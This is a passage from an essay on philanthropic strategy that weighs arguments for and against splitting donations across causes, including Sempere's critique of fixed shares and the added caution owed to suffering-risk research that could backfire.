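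Other people's giving can't offset the harm that a donor's research grant might add, because the hospital beds and malaria nets it funds will exist whatever this donor does. A donor who looks only at the combined portfolio of everyone who wants to help would miss this. That portfolio puts far less than a sixth into research, judging by the $600,000 that the two suffering-risk charities asked for between them in their latest appeals and the $418 million in grants that GiveWell alone committed in 2025.

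### Whether splitting is arbitrary or only comforts the giver

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed yearly shares waste money. In an invented example, a funder gives the same amount to hen campaigns and AI safety every year. In the first year, another $1 million would do 10 units of good for hens, while the last $1 million spent on AI safety does only 2. In the second year, the last $1 million spent on hens does 5, while another $1 million would do 6 for AI safety. If the funder moves $1 million from AI safety to hens in the first year and $1 million from hens to AI safety in the second, hens gain 5 units overall and AI safety gains 4, with the same total budget.

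Sempere accepts that worldviews could trade with each other to capture such gains, but the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as who bargained harder. He would prefer funders to decide how much they value each outcome and apply those values everywhere. Coefficient Giving partly does this by trying to equalise the good done by the last dollar within causes and sometimes across them.

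Sempere's trade is a clear gain only if each unit of AI safety work helps. He concedes in a footnote that speculative work might not reduce risk at all, or might increase it. A donor may therefore not know whether the second-year transfer produces 6 units of benefit or 6 of harm. Consistent exchange rates would make a portfolio more coherent, but they wouldn't show which parts of it backfire.

The number of worldviews can be arbitrary as well. If a funder with four equal shares separates suffering risks from other catastrophic risks, it now has five shares, and catastrophic risks as a whole rise from 25 to 40 per cent of the budget, although no fact about the world has changed. Setting shares by credibility avoids this if the funder divides the old category's credibility between the two new ones. The funder must still decide how credible each view is.

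Most small donors have less reason to split their giving. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification even to someone giving $100,000 a year, because that amount rarely exhausts the good opportunities in a cause. Coefficient Giving also thinks smaller donors may reasonably focus their giving. Suffering-risk research is a partial exception, because $100,000 is a large share of the $400,000 that one charity asked for.

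Karnofsky adds that a varied portfolio helps a funder judge its own record. If ten long shots in different causes produce no success, that is evidence of poor judgement. If each had a 20 per cent chance of success under a good funder and 2 per cent under a bad one, the good funder would have no successes about 11 per cent of the time and the bad one about 82 per cent. Suffering-risk research can't contribute to this test, because nobody would ever see its success. A funder could only hope that good judgement in other causes, such as hen welfare, carries over to it.

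One objection to splitting gifts between causes is that people do it to feel better. *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio* recommends that people who want to be confident they are doing some good give to several causes. A reader of the *Statistical foundations* essay replied by comparing two gifts. The first has a 60 per cent chance of helping two people and otherwise helps nobody. The second certainly helps one of the two, chosen by a coin toss. A cautious donor might prefer the second for its certainty, but each of the two people would prefer the first, because it gives them a 60 per cent chance of help instead of 50.

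The objection is stronger when a project might do harm. Under the worst estimate in the one-sixth example, a donor who gives 10 per cent to research and the rest to relief causes 0.5 units of harm through the research and does 0.9 units of good through the relief. The gift does good overall, but giving morphine to others does not help the victims of the research. Giving everything to relief would have done 1 unit of good and no harm.

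People who think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it have an extra reason to be cautious about research that might backfire. They may give less to the research, or insist on stronger evidence before giving at all, but their concern isn't a reason to add a gift to a hospice, because helping one person doesn't make up for wronging another.
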